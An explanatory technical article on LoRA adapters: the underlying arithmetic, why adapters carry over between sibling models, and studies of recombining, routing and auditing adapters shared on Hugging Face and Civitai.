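# Adapter Hubs and LoRA Marketplaces: How Shared Adapters Spread Capabilities and Traits Between Models

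## How an adapter changes a model and how it reaches other models

An adapter is a small file of numbers that changes how a large AI model behaves. People train adapters to give an image model a drawing style or the face of a particular person, to teach a language model a skill or a persona, or to make it stop refusing requests. They share the files on public websites. The largest, Hugging Face, hosts hundreds of thousands of LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapters, the most common kind, according to Liu, Je and colleagues (2026) in *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging*. One adapter often works on many separately maintained versions of the same model, so a trait (a lasting property of a model's output, such as a style or a readiness to refuse) can pass between models that did not descend from each other.

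The models discussed here are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on their weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. A checkpoint is a file that holds a complete set of weights. When a company trains a model from scratch and publishes the weights, others can use it as a base model. Examples include Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta with about eight billion weights, and the image model Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL). Users with suitable hardware can train a base model further on their own data (fine-tuning), combine it with other models (merging), or store its weights with fewer bits so that it fits on a smaller machine (quantisation). Each operation produces a derivative model, and two derivatives of the same base are called siblings.

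A hub is a site where anyone can upload and download models and adapters. According to *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023), Hugging Face began in New York in 2016 as a computational linguistics start-up and held over 300,000 model repositories by August 2023. Two years later, *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) counted 1.86 million models there. Civitai, a marketplace with its own on-site currency, is a similar hub for image models.

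### The arithmetic of LoRA

Most of a language model's weights sit in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. A layer takes a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a matrix W, and passes on Wx. If W has n rows and m columns, x has m entries and Wx has n. Ordinary fine-tuning may alter every entry of W, so the change is itself a matrix the size of W, and storing a fine-tuned model takes as much space as storing the base model.

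Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, started from a hypothesis about that change: that it has a low "intrinsic rank", meaning that it acts along only a few independent directions. If so, a product of two thin matrices can stand in for the full table:

W' = W + sBA

Here A has r rows and m columns, and B has n rows and r columns. Their product BA has n rows and m columns, the same shape as W, so the two can be added entry by entry. The number r, called the rank, is small. The experiments below use ranks from 4 to 64 on matrices thousands of entries wide. Multiplying x by A reduces the input to r numbers, and multiplying those by B produces n outputs, so the adapter's effect in that layer depends on the input only through those r numbers.

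The factor s sets the adapter's strength. Hu and colleagues set it to α/r, where α is a constant, so that they would not have to retune the training settings when they changed the rank r. Training changes only A and B and leaves W fixed. B starts as all zeros, so BA is also zero and the model initially behaves exactly like its base. A user can still raise or lower s after training.

A square matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds 16,777,216 values. At rank 16, A and B hold 65,536 values each, and their total of 131,072 is 0.78% of the full matrix. For a matrix with n rows and m columns, an adapter of rank r needs r × (n + m) values, so the adapter's size for a whole model can be calculated from the dimensions of the model's matrices. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the dimensions of the 8B version: 32 layers, a width of 4,096, and a width of 14,336 in the feed-forward part,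 which processes each position in the text separately. The attention part, which relates positions to one another, has four matrices. Two of them (key and value) are narrower because the model's 32 attention heads share eight sets of keys and values, each 128 numbers wide.

| Matrices in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B | Rows and columns | Adapter values at rank 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Query and output (2 matrices) | 4,096 and 4,096 | 131,072 each |
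| Key and value (2 matrices) | 1,024 and 4,096 | 81,920 each |
| Feed-forward (3 matrices) | 14,336 and 4,096, in either order | 294,912 each |
| One layer, all seven | | 1,310,720 |
| All 32 layers | | 41,943,040 |

*Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025) reproduces the model's published configuration, which specifies a 16-bit number format, or two bytes per value. At that precision, the adapter takes up about 84 MB and the full model about 16 GB.

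An adapter's size depends on its rank and on which matrices it modifies. *Heirloom* (2026) reports that a rank-16 adapter on every projection of Qwen3-1.7B, a language model small enough for a phone, has 17.4 million values and takes up 35 MB. Hu and colleagues reached the same 35 MB for GPT-3, a model a hundred times larger, by using rank 4 on only two of the attention matrices. A full GPT-3 checkpoint takes up 350 GB, so a hundred customised versions would need about 35 TB as full copies, but only 354 GB as one base model with a hundred adapters.

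### From a Microsoft paper to the image-model community

Before LoRA, between 2017 and 2019, several groups built adapters by inserting small trainable layers into otherwise frozen networks. These layers had to run in sequence with the rest of the network, which slowed it down. When Hu and colleagues at Microsoft timed two such designs on GPT-2 medium with a single short input, they measured slowdowns of 21% and 30%. LoRA avoids this slowdown because its update can be added directly to the existing matrices. The team designed LoRA with language models in mind, to help large providers run many customised versions of one very large model.

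Users of Stable Diffusion, a family of openly published image models, began adopting LoRA in late 2022. They already had DreamBooth, a technique for training the model on one's own objects or styles, but it produced a full checkpoint every time. *LoRA faster fine tuning of Stable Diffusion*, an early account from the model-hosting company Replicate, reports that DreamBooth took around twenty minutes to train and produced a file of several gigabytes. A LoRA version by the independent developer Simo Ryu took as little as eight minutes and produced a file of about 5 MB.

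Ryu's project description, preserved in a copy titled *Using LoRA to fine tune on illustration dataset*, advertised an "insanely small end result, easy to share and download". The software could also merge LoRAs into full checkpoints and convert the results for a popular program that people ran on their own computers. Hugging Face had released its own training scripts by February 2023, according to Synced's *Hugging Face Releases LoRA Scripts for Efficient Stable Diffusion Fine Tuning* (2023). Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues later presented LyCORIS, an open-source library that offers LoRA and several variants for Stable Diffusion.

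Adapter files are small, so adapters take few resources to make, store and send, but their size doesn't explain why an adapter should work on a model that the adapter's maker never saw.

### Why an adapter works on sibling models

Suppose a second developer fine-tunes the same base model for another purpose. This fine-tuning changes the matrix W in the base to W + F in the sibling model. Anyone with both checkpoints can compute F by subtraction. *Improving Instruct Models for Free* (2025), which builds on earlier work by Fleshman and Van Durme, treats such a difference as an adapter and applies it at partial strength.

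A user now loads the first developer's adapter on the sibling. The layer computes

(W + F + sBA)x = Wx + Fx + sBAx

The last term is what the adapter would contribute on the original base. Within a single layer, and for the same input x, the two changes add up.

Later layers, however, receive different inputs, because Fx has altered the first layer's output and non-linear operations between the layers transform the difference further. The next layer receives x + δ instead of the x it received during the adapter's training, so the adapter contributes sBAx + sBAδ. The harm from the second term depends on the direction of δ. As *LoRAtorio* (2025) points out, an adapter responds only to inputs with some component along the r directions that A picks out, and has a negligible effect on the rest. The adapter's effect therefore weakens if F shifts the inputs away from those directions, while a shift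 along them makes the adapter do something its maker did not train it to do. A larger F generally produces a larger δ, and δ can build up from layer to layer.

A second problem would exist even in a one-layer model. The adapter's maker chose A and B to suit W, but the best adapter for W + F may be different, for instance because F already supplies part of the skill or works against it.

The most favourable evidence for reusing an adapter after its base model has been updated comes from Khan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PortLLM*. They trained rank-8 adapters for seven tasks on Mistral-7B, trained the base model further on a general collection of instructions and answers, and then added the old adapters to the updated model unchanged. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, the updated model scored 87.46% without an adapter, 90.24% with the old adapter, and 90.67% with a newly trained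 one. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it scored 15.16% without an adapter, 41.32% with the old adapter, and 34.95% with a newly trained one.

Khan and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason. They call the difference between the new adapter and the old one a residual, and they consider it negligible because the updated weights with the old adapter added are on average 136 times larger, by one common measure of a matrix's size. This is weaker support than it looks, because any adapter is tiny compared with the weights it modifies. The ratio doesn't show whether the residual is small compared with the adapter, which is the comparison that matters. The task scores are better evidence, but they come from a mild case, since the update to the base in these runs was itself low-rank, with rank 64.

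Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test of the idea in *ReLoRA*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B further on biomedical papers, Amazon reviews, computer science papers and news articles in turn, saving a version after each stage. They then applied an adapter trained on the original model to each of the four versions and tested each pair on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from many subjects. Every pair scored lower than the adapter on its original model but higher than the same version without the adapter. Some of the loss may come from the further training, which can erode what a model knew, rather than from a poor match between adapter and model.

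The last of the four versions was the best, although it had been trained the most. Xu and colleagues suspect that news resembles the text Meta first trained the model on. If they are right, the size of F is only a rough guide to fit, and its direction also matters.

The same arithmetic applies when the second model was trained from the first. Publishers often release a language model as both a pre-trained base and an instruction-tuned version that answers requests. In *GIFT*, Ruan, Du and colleagues (2026) trained rank-64 adapters on the base versions with 2,000 worked mathematics problems, then merged them into the instruction-tuned versions. In the table, the plain transfer follows an existing method, and the last column shows the results of training directly on the instruction-tuned model.

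| Instruction-tuned model | Average score on five mathematics tests | After merging an adapter from the plain base | After direct training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.8 | 18.0 | 8.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16.5 | 16.7 | 8.4 |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | 16.8 | 17.4 | 12.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.3 | 38.0 | 21.2 |

Transfer helped three models slightly and hurt the strongest, Qwen. The likely cause is the training material, from which a model already good at mathematics had little to learn. Poor fit is a less likely explanation because direct training, where fit is not an issue, did far more damage. Ruan and colleagues got better results when they weighted each word of the training text according to the probability the instruction-tuned model assigned to it. With adapters trained this way, Llama 3.1 8B rose to 22.0 and Qwen2.5 7B to 42.9.

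The best-known demonstration among image models is an adapter that speeds up generation and leaves the subject matter alone. An image model builds a picture in a series of steps, often twenty or more. In *LCM-LoRA*, Luo, Tan and colleagues (2023) trained adapters that reduce this to about four. They report that users can plug these adapters into fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion, or combine them with style adapters, without further training. In their examples, the two adapters' changes are added together, with the style adapter at 0.8 of its strength and the speed adapter at full strength. Their evidence is a set of sample images, which doesn't measure how much quality is lost on an unfamiliar checkpoint.

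Adding an adapter to a model requires matrices of the same shape in the same places, so Luo and colleagues had to train a separate adapter for each base: Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL, and SSD-1B, a smaller relative of SDXL with 1.3 billion weights instead of 3.5 billion. *Heirloom* describes how a phone's personal adapter can no longer be attached when the vendor ships a new base model with fewer layers, most of which use a different attention mechanism.

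Several groups have built converters for such cases. *LoRA-X* (2025) relies on the strong correlation between corresponding layers of related image models, and *Cross-LoRA* (2025) aligns the matrices of unrelated language models such as Qwen, Llama and Gemma so that an adapter for one can be recomputed for another. Converted adapters don't exactly match natively trained ones, and in *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning in Diffusion Models* (2025) the difference was larger when the two image models had different architectures. Without a converter, an adapter is limited to the family of one base model, and even there it may fit poorly on a checkpoint that has been heavily retrained.

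### Three routes from one model to another

The simplest route is to load the adapter at run time. The user keeps the checkpoint and the adapter as separate files, and the software combines them in memory. Hu and colleagues stressed that this can be quickly undone by subtracting BA, and that adding another adapter's product then lets the same machine serve a different purpose. One downloaded adapter can work with every compatible checkpoint on a user's disk without changing the checkpoint files.

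Merging makes the change permanent. Someone computes W + sBA for every matrix, saves the result as a new checkpoint and publishes it. The checkpoint contains no separate adapter, and people who download it get the trait whether or not they know about it. An investigator with the exact base could subtract W and find a low-rank difference, which is a sign of a merged adapter. If the publisher merged the adapter into a fine-tuned sibling of the base, subtracting W gives F + sBA, where F is the change from fine-tuning, and the investigator can't tell from this sum alone which part came from the adapter. Quantisation rounds the weights, which makes the adapter's change even harder to identify.

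That leaves the written record, which depends on the uploader. Hugging Face attaches metadata tags to each model, and some of them name the model's parent. An uploader who has merged an adapter into a checkpoint can name the adapter, the checkpoint, both or neither. Laufer and colleagues found that only 67% of models had a model card, which is supposed to describe a model's origin and use. Some of the LoRAs that Liu and colleagues collected for Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct contained matrices whose shapes did not match the base model the uploader had stated.

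The third route is copying. Anyone can download an adapter and upload it to another site, where it works exactly as before. The original page's description, comments and download count don't come with the file, and the original hub can't remove the copy because it can delete only what it hosts. Each copy is 84 MB or less, so storing it costs almost nothing.

All three routes differ from inheritance, the usual way traits pass between models, in which a child model starts from its parent's weights and keeps whatever further training does not overwrite. Laufer and colleagues drew family trees of models from Hugging Face metadata. Their tree for Granite 3.1, an IBM language model, has 147 members over five generations. The base model has eighteen children, five of them fine-tunes and the rest quantised versions, and only two of the eighteen have children of their own. *Economies of Open Intelligence*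 (2025) reports that models at least two derivations from their origin account for 7% of Hugging Face model downloads, so long lines of descent seem to account for a modest share of use.

Horizontal spread occurs when a trait passes between models and neither descends from the other. Biologists use the same word when bacteria pick up genes from neighbours instead of parents. If an artist trains a style adapter on SDXL and ten people load it on ten different SDXL derivatives, all ten models produce the style, though none inherited it from its parent. Merging combines horizontal spread with inheritance, because every later fine-tune and quantised copy of the merged checkpoint also receives the trait.

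Model family trees capture this badly. To compare relatives, Laufer and colleagues kept only the fine-tuning links and excluded merges, adapters and quantised versions, so that every model had a single parent. Their full dataset does include adapters, but it lists each one as a child of the base model its uploader declared. It doesn't show the ten checkpoints on which people ran the artist's file, and the adapter's download count would be the same if everyone had run it on plain SDXL.

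## LoraHub and the recombining of shared language-model adapters

A user who wants a particular skill can load an adapter for it only if someone has trained one. In *LoraHub*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2023) tried to remove this requirement by combining adapters for other tasks into a new one, using a handful of examples of the user's task to determine how much each adapter contributes. If this worked with adapters uploaded by strangers, a hub would offer many more skills than it has adapters.

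The paper, by Huang and colleagues at Sea AI Lab in Singapore, Washington University in St. Louis and the Allen Institute for AI, also proposed such a hub. People would be able to share or sell adapters there while keeping their training data private. Software would pick and combine adapters for each customer, who would need only an ordinary CPU. The team released its own adapters on Hugging Face and used only those in its experiments, so all the adapters it combined came from one team.

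### How LoraHub builds a new adapter

The main experiments used FLAN-T5-large, a language model that Google had fine-tuned on a large collection of tasks written as instructions. Huang and colleagues trained rank-16 adapters on nearly 200 tasks from that collection. For each run they drew 20 adapters at random. They kept the number small because good coefficients become harder to find as the set grows.

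The first stage, COMPOSE, gives each adapter i a coefficient wᵢ and adds up the two kinds of thin matrix separately. With an adapter written as BA, the combined weight change is

(w₁B₁ + w₂B₂ + … + w₂₀B₂₀)(w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + … + w₂₀A₂₀)

The LoraHub paper swaps the names of the two matrices, writing each adapter as AB instead of BA, but the operation is the same. It works only for adapters with the same base model and rank, whose matrices have matching shapes.

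Multiplying two sums is different from adding two products. Take two rank-1 adapters, each with a coefficient of 0.5. LoraHub's formula gives

(0.5B₁ + 0.5B₂)(0.5A₁ + 0.5A₂) = 0.25B₁A₁ + 0.25B₂A₂ + 0.25B₁A₂ + 0.25B₂A₁

Adding the two adapters' products at the same coefficients gives only 0.5B₁A₁ + 0.5B₂A₂. LoraHub's formula also produces the cross-terms B₁A₂ and B₂A₁, which pair one adapter's input matrix with the other's output matrix. Suppose adapter 1 reads the first of two input numbers and changes the first of two outputs, while adapter 2 does the same with the second input and output. For the input (1, 0), adding the products changes the output by (0.5, 0). LoraHub's formula changes it by (0.25, 0.25), so half the change is in the second output, which adapter 1 doesn't affect on its own.

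With 20 adapters, the formula produces 20 terms that each involve a single adapter and 380 cross-terms. Each adapter's own term is multiplied by the square of its coefficient. The search can produce negative coefficients, but a coefficient of −0.5 still adds the adapter at a strength of 0.25, and the minus sign affects only the cross-terms. Two files that behave identically alone can also combine differently with other adapters. For example, doubling B₁ and halving A₁ leaves the product B₁A₁ unchanged, but it doubles the cross-terms that contain B₁ and halves those that contain A₁.

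The formula keeps the combined adapter compact, at rank 16, whereas the sum of 20 separate products could have a rank as high as 320. Its drawback is that testing the adapters one by one reveals little about the combination, so testers could miss adapters that turn harmful only when combined.

The second stage, ADAPT, searches for good coefficients. It scores each set of coefficients on five examples of the new task by computing

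L + 0.05 × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₂₀|)

and looks for the lowest total. L is the cross-entropy loss, which is high when the model assigns a low probability to the correct answers. The rest is a penalty on large coefficients, to discourage extreme settings that happen to suit the five examples. All coefficients start at zero, where the model is simply the unmodified base, and they must stay between −1.5 and 1.5.

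The search mainly uses CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), which draws sets of coefficients from a bell-shaped probability distribution, scores them, and then shifts the distribution's centre and shape towards the sets that scored well. Because it uses only the scores, it avoids the large amount of memory that ordinary training needs to compute gradients, which measure how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. Huang and colleagues ran CMA-ES for at most 40 steps, which took less than a minute on one data-centre graphics card. They reported memory use of about 5 GB, compared with 34 GB for training a LoRA.

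### What LoraHub gained on its own adapters

Huang and colleagues evaluated the method on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 tasks that are difficult for language models. An answer counts as correct only if it matches the expected text exactly. The scores in the table are averages over three runs, each with a different set of five examples. The last column gives the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes.

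| Method | Average score | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Base model alone (zero-shot) | 27.0 | 111.6 |
| LoraHub | 34.7 | 111.6 |
| Base model with the five examples in the prompt | 37.3 | 597.8 |
| New LoRA trained on the five examples | 37.7 | 111.6 |
| All weights fine-tuned on the five examples | 42.1 | 111.6 |

LoraHub beat both the base model and the best single adapter, which scored 31.7 when the team chose it by its loss on the five examples. It did worse than putting the same examples in the prompt, but that method has to include them with every question. If each of the 40 search steps runs the model once on the five examples, the search uses about 22,000 tokens. LoraHub saves 486 tokens per question, so its total savings exceed the tokens used in the search after about 46 questions. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend prompting for one-off jobs and LoraHub for recurring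 tasks.

The comparison with the newly trained LoRA is less favorable to a marketplace. That LoRA used the same five examples, needed no one else's adapters, added no extra tokens per question, and scored three points higher than LoraHub. LoraHub's remaining advantages were that it used less memory and didn't require gradient-based training.

Huang and colleagues also emphasise the best of the three runs, where LoraHub averaged 41.2, compared with 38.4 for prompting. A user can't count on that result, because picking the best run requires the answers to the test questions. The scores varied mainly with which 20 adapters the team drew. When the team instead chose the 20 with the lowest loss on the examples, the average rose only from 34.7 to 35.4.

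The gain was also very uneven. Almost all of it came from six of the 27 tasks: date understanding, resolving ambiguous pronouns, adjective order, and three versions of a logical deduction puzzle. On the other 21, LoraHub improved on the base model by about 0.1 points on average. The base model scored 0.0 on the pronoun task and on the three-object version of the puzzle. Both are multiple-choice, so random guessing would have scored higher, and the base model was probably giving answers in the wrong format. Some of LoraHub's gain may therefore come from correcting the format. This is unlikely to explain all of it, because LoraHub scored 45.7 on the three-object puzzle, where guessing would score about 33.

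Another reason to doubt that the adapters brought many new skills is that Huang and colleagues took their tasks from the collection on which Google had already fine-tuned FLAN-T5, so the adapters mostly strengthened abilities that the model had already learned in training. The team repeated the experiment with plain T5-large, which lacks that fine-tuning and scored zero on every task but one. LoraHub raised its average to 20.8. The adapters clearly supplied something T5-large lacked, though it may have been largely the ability to follow instructions at all.

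In a separate test, the team added an adapter trained on WikiTableQuestions, a dataset of questions about tables, and used the same dataset as the target task. The search gave this adapter the largest coefficient, and the combination did slightly better than the adapter alone. The method could therefore find an exact match among about 20 candidates, but the test did not measure how often a public hub contains a useful match.

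### The test on adapters from Hugging Face

Liu and colleagues tested this with LoRAs people had uploaded for Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct. They removed files with missing licences, unusual designs or broken values, which left 958. These adapters varied far more than LoraHub's. Their ranks ranged from 4 to 512, but LoraHub's formula requires equal ranks, so the team padded the smaller matrices with zeros before combining them.

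The team assembled 62 tasks, including science questions, school mathematics, sorting tweets by topic, and judging in six languages whether one sentence follows from another. Each task came with 100 examples. For comparison, the team trained a new LoRA on 80 of them and used the other 20 to decide which version to keep. Earlier work on combining adapters had often left out this comparison, although anyone with examples for setting coefficients can also train on them.

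Liu and colleagues first tried the uploaded adapters one at a time, adjusting each adapter's strength separately in every matrix it modifies. On several tasks, the best adapters improved on the base model by more than 5% in relative terms, but on some tasks none helped noticeably. Few did much better than the newly trained LoRA.

They then compared several ways of combining adapters, including one they developed by testing many designs. Their method selects the 30 adapters that score best on the task's examples and adds their products, so it creates no cross-terms. It gives each adapter a separate coefficient for every matrix in every layer and sets these coefficients by gradient-based training. The table shows average accuracy over the 62 tasks, first without and then with the new LoRA among the adapters to be combined.

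| Method | Without the new LoRA | With the new LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, no adapter | 0.467 | – |
| Plain average of 30 random uploads | 0.496 | 0.536 |
| LoraHub with 30 random uploads | 0.563 | 0.663 |
| Liu and colleagues' method, 30 selected uploads | 0.652 | 0.675 |
| The same method, uploads replaced by random values | – | 0.672 |
| New LoRA alone | – | 0.657 |

LoraHub improved on the base model by almost ten points, but the new LoRA beat the base model by nineteen. Liu and colleagues suspect that LoraHub's main weakness is having only one coefficient per adapter. The gradient-free search seems to matter less, since setting the same 30 coefficients by gradient-based training raised accuracy only from 0.590 to 0.607 on a subset of 20 tasks.

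Their own method scored 0.652 without including the new LoRA, almost matching it. The uploads don't fully explain this result. An adapter that modifies seven matrices in each of Llama's 32 layers has 224 coefficients under this method, so 30 such adapters have 6,720. Setting that many numbers on the task's examples is itself a form of training, and it could improve results even with mediocre adapters. The choice of uploads still mattered, because selected uploads clearly outperformed randomly chosen ones when the new LoRA was absent.

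Adding the new LoRA to the selected uploads produced the highest accuracy, 0.675. To find out what the uploads contributed, Liu and colleagues kept the new LoRA and replaced every value in the other adapters with a random number of the same typical size. Accuracy fell only to 0.672, even though random numbers hold no skill. Merging with the real uploads had improved on the new LoRA alone by 1.8 points, and merging with the randomized ones still improved on it by 1.5.

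Liu and colleagues interpret this as regularisation, which is anything that keeps a model from fitting chance features of a small training set. On this reading, the extra adapters helped by disturbing or averaging the new LoRA's changes, whatever those adapters contained. The team checked the idea by training the new LoRA with standard regularisers, such as switching off random parts of the network. The best of these reached 0.659, well short of 0.672. Random adapters evidently help in some way that the usual techniques don't, and the team suggests the large number of coefficients as one possible reason. The merging step also rescales the new LoRA separately in every matrix, which might help by itself. Whichever explanation is right, the experiment is strong evidence against the uploads having passed on skills in this setting.

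Transfer did occur when the adapters were closely related to the task. Liu and colleagues took the 62 LoRAs they had trained for their own tasks and combined each one with the LoRAs from other tasks that scored best on its task's examples. This consistently worked better than combining it with uploads from Hugging Face. When they skipped the top 5, 10, 15 or 20 LoRAs in the ranking and used the next ones, performance fell with each step, almost to the level of random values. A moderately related adapter was therefore a poor substitute for a close match, and the pool of 958 uploads seldom held a close match for these tasks.

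The team repeated the study with 1,956 uploads for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a smaller model from another developer. LoraHub alone scored 0.542, below the base model's 0.578. A new LoRA scored 0.668, and the team's own method scored 0.681 with that LoRA included. Random values again did about as well as the selected uploads once the new LoRA was in the pool, so the finding is not specific to Llama.

Recycling looks better when examples are very scarce. With ten examples per task, real uploads did better than random values, and the team's method scored 0.578 without a new LoRA, compared with 0.546 for the new LoRA alone and 0.517 for LoraHub. It is unclear whether the method improved on the base model here. The results list the base model at 0.578, which is Qwen's score in the main comparison, but the experiment appears to have used Llama, which scored 0.467 there.

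### Adapters for the wrong version of a model

A weak result could reflect poor adapter files as well as a poor method. Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026), in *Audit Before You Merge*, object that Liu and colleagues screened only for mismatched shapes and invalid values. Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B have matrices of the same shapes, so an adapter made for one passes a shape check and loads on the other without an error.

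Aharon and colleagues propose two checks before merging. The adapter's configuration file must name exactly the base model in use, and the size of the adapter's total weight change, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared entries, must exceed 1.0. One supposed coding adapter for Llama 3.1 had a weight change of size 0.02 and left the model's output practically unchanged.

They applied the checks to 80 adapters from Hugging Face, 40 from searches for Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct and 40 from searches for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. Six passed, all for Llama. Of the 62 that loaded, 41 listed a different base model from the one the team had specified.

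The 7.5% pass rate is an imperfect measure of how many files are broken, because an adapter made for Mistral v0.2 counts as a failure even if it works well there. The team drew its sample from search results, which Hugging Face orders by relevance and popularity, so the sample reflects what a careless searcher would find rather than the hub as a whole. With 40 adapters per model, the rates are also imprecise. The size limit is strict as well, since one of the four Llama adapters the team considered sound measured only 1.07.

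The 80 adapters did not come from Liu and colleagues' pool either. That team selected uploads by their stated base model, which should exclude many of the mismatches that a text search brings up. This method would not catch an adapter whose page and configuration file name different base models. Aharon and colleagues found one such adapter, which was listed for Llama 3.1 but had a configuration file that named Llama 3.

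The team used the Llama 3 adapter to show how much one such file can distort a measurement. Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct scored 70.7% on GSM8K's school mathematics problems. Adding four sound adapters at full strength lowered the score to 61.5%. Replacing two of them with the near-empty coding adapter and the Llama 3 adapter lowered it to 49.1%, so the measured damage from merging grew by about 12 points. The near-empty adapter had almost no effect when the team added it alone, so the Llama 3 adapter accounts for nearly all of the difference.

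It is less certain that the wrong base version caused the damage. The Llama 3 adapter had a size of about 46, while the four sound ones ranged from 1.1 to 16.6. Adding a change that large at full strength on top of others might have hurt the model even on the correct base. Adapters also often keep much of their effect when their base model is trained further, as the experiments with updated versions of Mistral and Llama showed. Testing the adapter on Llama 3 itself, or shrinking it to the size of the others, would help separate the two causes.

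The objection also affects some of Liu and colleagues' results more than others. It is most serious for plain averages and for LoraHub, which both used randomly chosen uploads, although LoraHub can give a harmful adapter a coefficient near zero. The team's own method selects adapters by their scores on the task, so it would rarely pick a file that ruins the model. Bad files could still have reduced the number of useful candidates, but they can't explain why random numbers did nearly as well as the uploads with the best scores.

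Even adapters that passed the audit were often weak. Aharon and colleagues tested each of the four sound Llama adapters on its own. The mathematics adapter raised the score on a set of 500 harder problems from 15.4% to 16.4%, which is within the margin of error, and lowered the GSM8K score by almost five points. The coding adapter scored three points below the base model on programming problems. On Mistral, a different mathematics adapter raised the GSM8K score by 2.9 points. Four adapters are too few to characterise a hub, but the results suggest that some uploads would add little skill to an instruction-tuned model, whatever the merging method.

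### Choosing adapters for each question

LoraHub uses one combination of adapters for a whole task. Routing methods instead keep the adapters separate and choose among them for each question, so a large collection can stay available without every adapter affecting every answer. Several groups published such methods in 2025 and 2026, and their results are more favourable to reuse.

*LoRAWeaver* (D Souza, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) routes questions to adapters by comparing the directions of the changes the adapters produce. The method first runs examples of each adapter's training task through that adapter and stores the average direction of the resulting change. When a question arrives, every adapter processes it, and the method picks the adapters whose change points closest to their stored direction. It makes this choice separately for each matrix that the adapters modify. The intuition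 is that an adapter's effect on a familiar kind of question should resemble its effect on its training examples.

They tested it on the plain Llama 2 models with 48 adapters that other researchers had trained and published, each for a different task. To see whether skills carried over to other tasks, they withheld the adapter for the task being tested. The seven-billion-weight model then averaged 47.7, compared with 58.2 when it used the task's own adapter. The 13-billion-weight model averaged 54.5, compared with 62.7. On the smaller model, the method scored only 0.8 points higher than SpectR, a router from 2025.

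Results differed widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. On the smaller model, borrowed adapters scored 64.0 at working out what a pronoun refers to, compared with 53.0 for the tasks' own adapters. On commonsense reading comprehension, they scored 39.0, compared with 71.0. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that transfer depends on having a closely related task in the pool. The method also needs examples from each adapter's training data, which many uploaders don't provide.

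Dhasade, Kermarrec and colleagues (2026), in *Effective LoRA Adapter Routing using Task Representations*, avoid that requirement by testing the adapters. They assemble reference tasks with up to 200 labelled examples each and look for the adapter that scores best on each task. To save computation, they try all the adapters on a few examples, drop the worst, and test the rest on more. For each new question, the method finds the three reference tasks whose examples are most similar to it and adds together the outputs of their adapters, giving more weight to the closer matches. Because it adds outputs, it creates no cross-terms.

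The team used the same 48 tasks and expressed each score as a percentage of what the task's own adapter achieves. On the smaller Llama 2 model, routing reached 101.2% when the right adapter was available. When the team removed both that adapter and the task's examples, routing reached 88.4% with three adapters and 81.8% with only one.

Dhasade and colleagues then replaced the 48 research adapters with 1,567 collected from Hugging Face, without knowing what data those adapters had been trained on. The score on unseen tasks fell only from 88.4% to 85.7%. When the router had labelled examples of the new task, but still no adapter that the team had trained for it, the public collection reached 89.6%. This is the best evidence among these studies that a large, disorderly public collection can be useful.

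The percentages include whatever the base model could have done without any adapter, so they do not directly measure transferred skill. The choice of model probably matters too. Plain Llama 2 was not trained to follow instructions, so almost any competent instruction adapter should improve its answers on such tasks. Liu and colleagues started from a model that already followed instructions, so any improvement had to come from something more specific in the uploaded adapters. LoraHub's results with plain T5 and FLAN-T5 are consistent with this.

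Liu and colleagues also tried Arrow, an earlier router that picks adapters by examining their weights. Given 30 random uploads for Llama 3.1, it scored 0.471, barely above the base model's 0.467. Given 30 uploads that had done well on the task's examples, it scored 0.564. Finding useful adapters therefore depended largely on labelled examples, as it does in Dhasade and colleagues' system. A user with 100 labelled examples could still do better by training a new LoRA, which scored 0.657, so public adapters are most likely to be worth searching when examples are few or when one system has to handle many kinds of question.

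## Hugging Face: why language-model users mostly publish merged full weights

Someone who trains a LoRA for a language model can publish the small adapter file or merge it into the base model and publish the complete checkpoint. Language-model users appear to rely on complete checkpoints much more than image-model users do. But the evidence is better for downloads than for uploads, and the available counts don't show how many complete checkpoints contain a merged adapter.

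### How the Hub records a model's parents

Each model or adapter on Hugging Face has its own repository, a folder with a public page. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards* documentation, an uploader can name the parent model in a metadata field called base_model. The site then lists the upload as a fine-tune, adapter, quantised version or merge of that parent, and infers which it is unless the uploader specifies it. Users can then look up the models and adapters derived from a given parent.

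In this system, a merge is a model made from two or more parents, and the uploader is supposed to list them all. If someone merges a LoRA into a base model and lists only the base, the result has one parent and a full set of weights, so it would normally appear as a fine-tune, alongside models whose makers trained every weight without an adapter. None of the four relations is specific to checkpoints with a merged adapter.

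The base_model field is also optional, and even a large publisher may not fill it in at first. The change history in Protect AI's *meta-llama / Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct* shows that the base_model entry for Meta's model was added in a separate edit, after changes to the model's page and chat template. In 2024 a Hugging Face employee, julien-c, asked bartowski, who publishes quantised models, to add the field to one of his uploads, and bartowski replied that he would include it from then on.

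Some uploads have no recorded parent. The description of LLM Privacy Benchmark's *Llama3.1-8b-instruct-LLMPC-Red-Team* lists Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct as its source, but the site's family tree starts with the derivative. The maker of *Baddie FLX*, an image adapter, put the base_model line in the body of the page instead of in the metadata. The site displays a warning about the missing metadata and doesn't track the adapter's downloads.

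Hugging Face can list the correct parent for a model but the wrong relation between the two. It lists basecompute's *Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct* as a fine-tune of Meta's model, although the repository consists of 4-bit and 8-bit versions of that model. It lists alamios's *Meta-Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-GGUF-f16* as quantised, although alamios converted the same model to a different file format at 16 bits per weight, no fewer than in the original.

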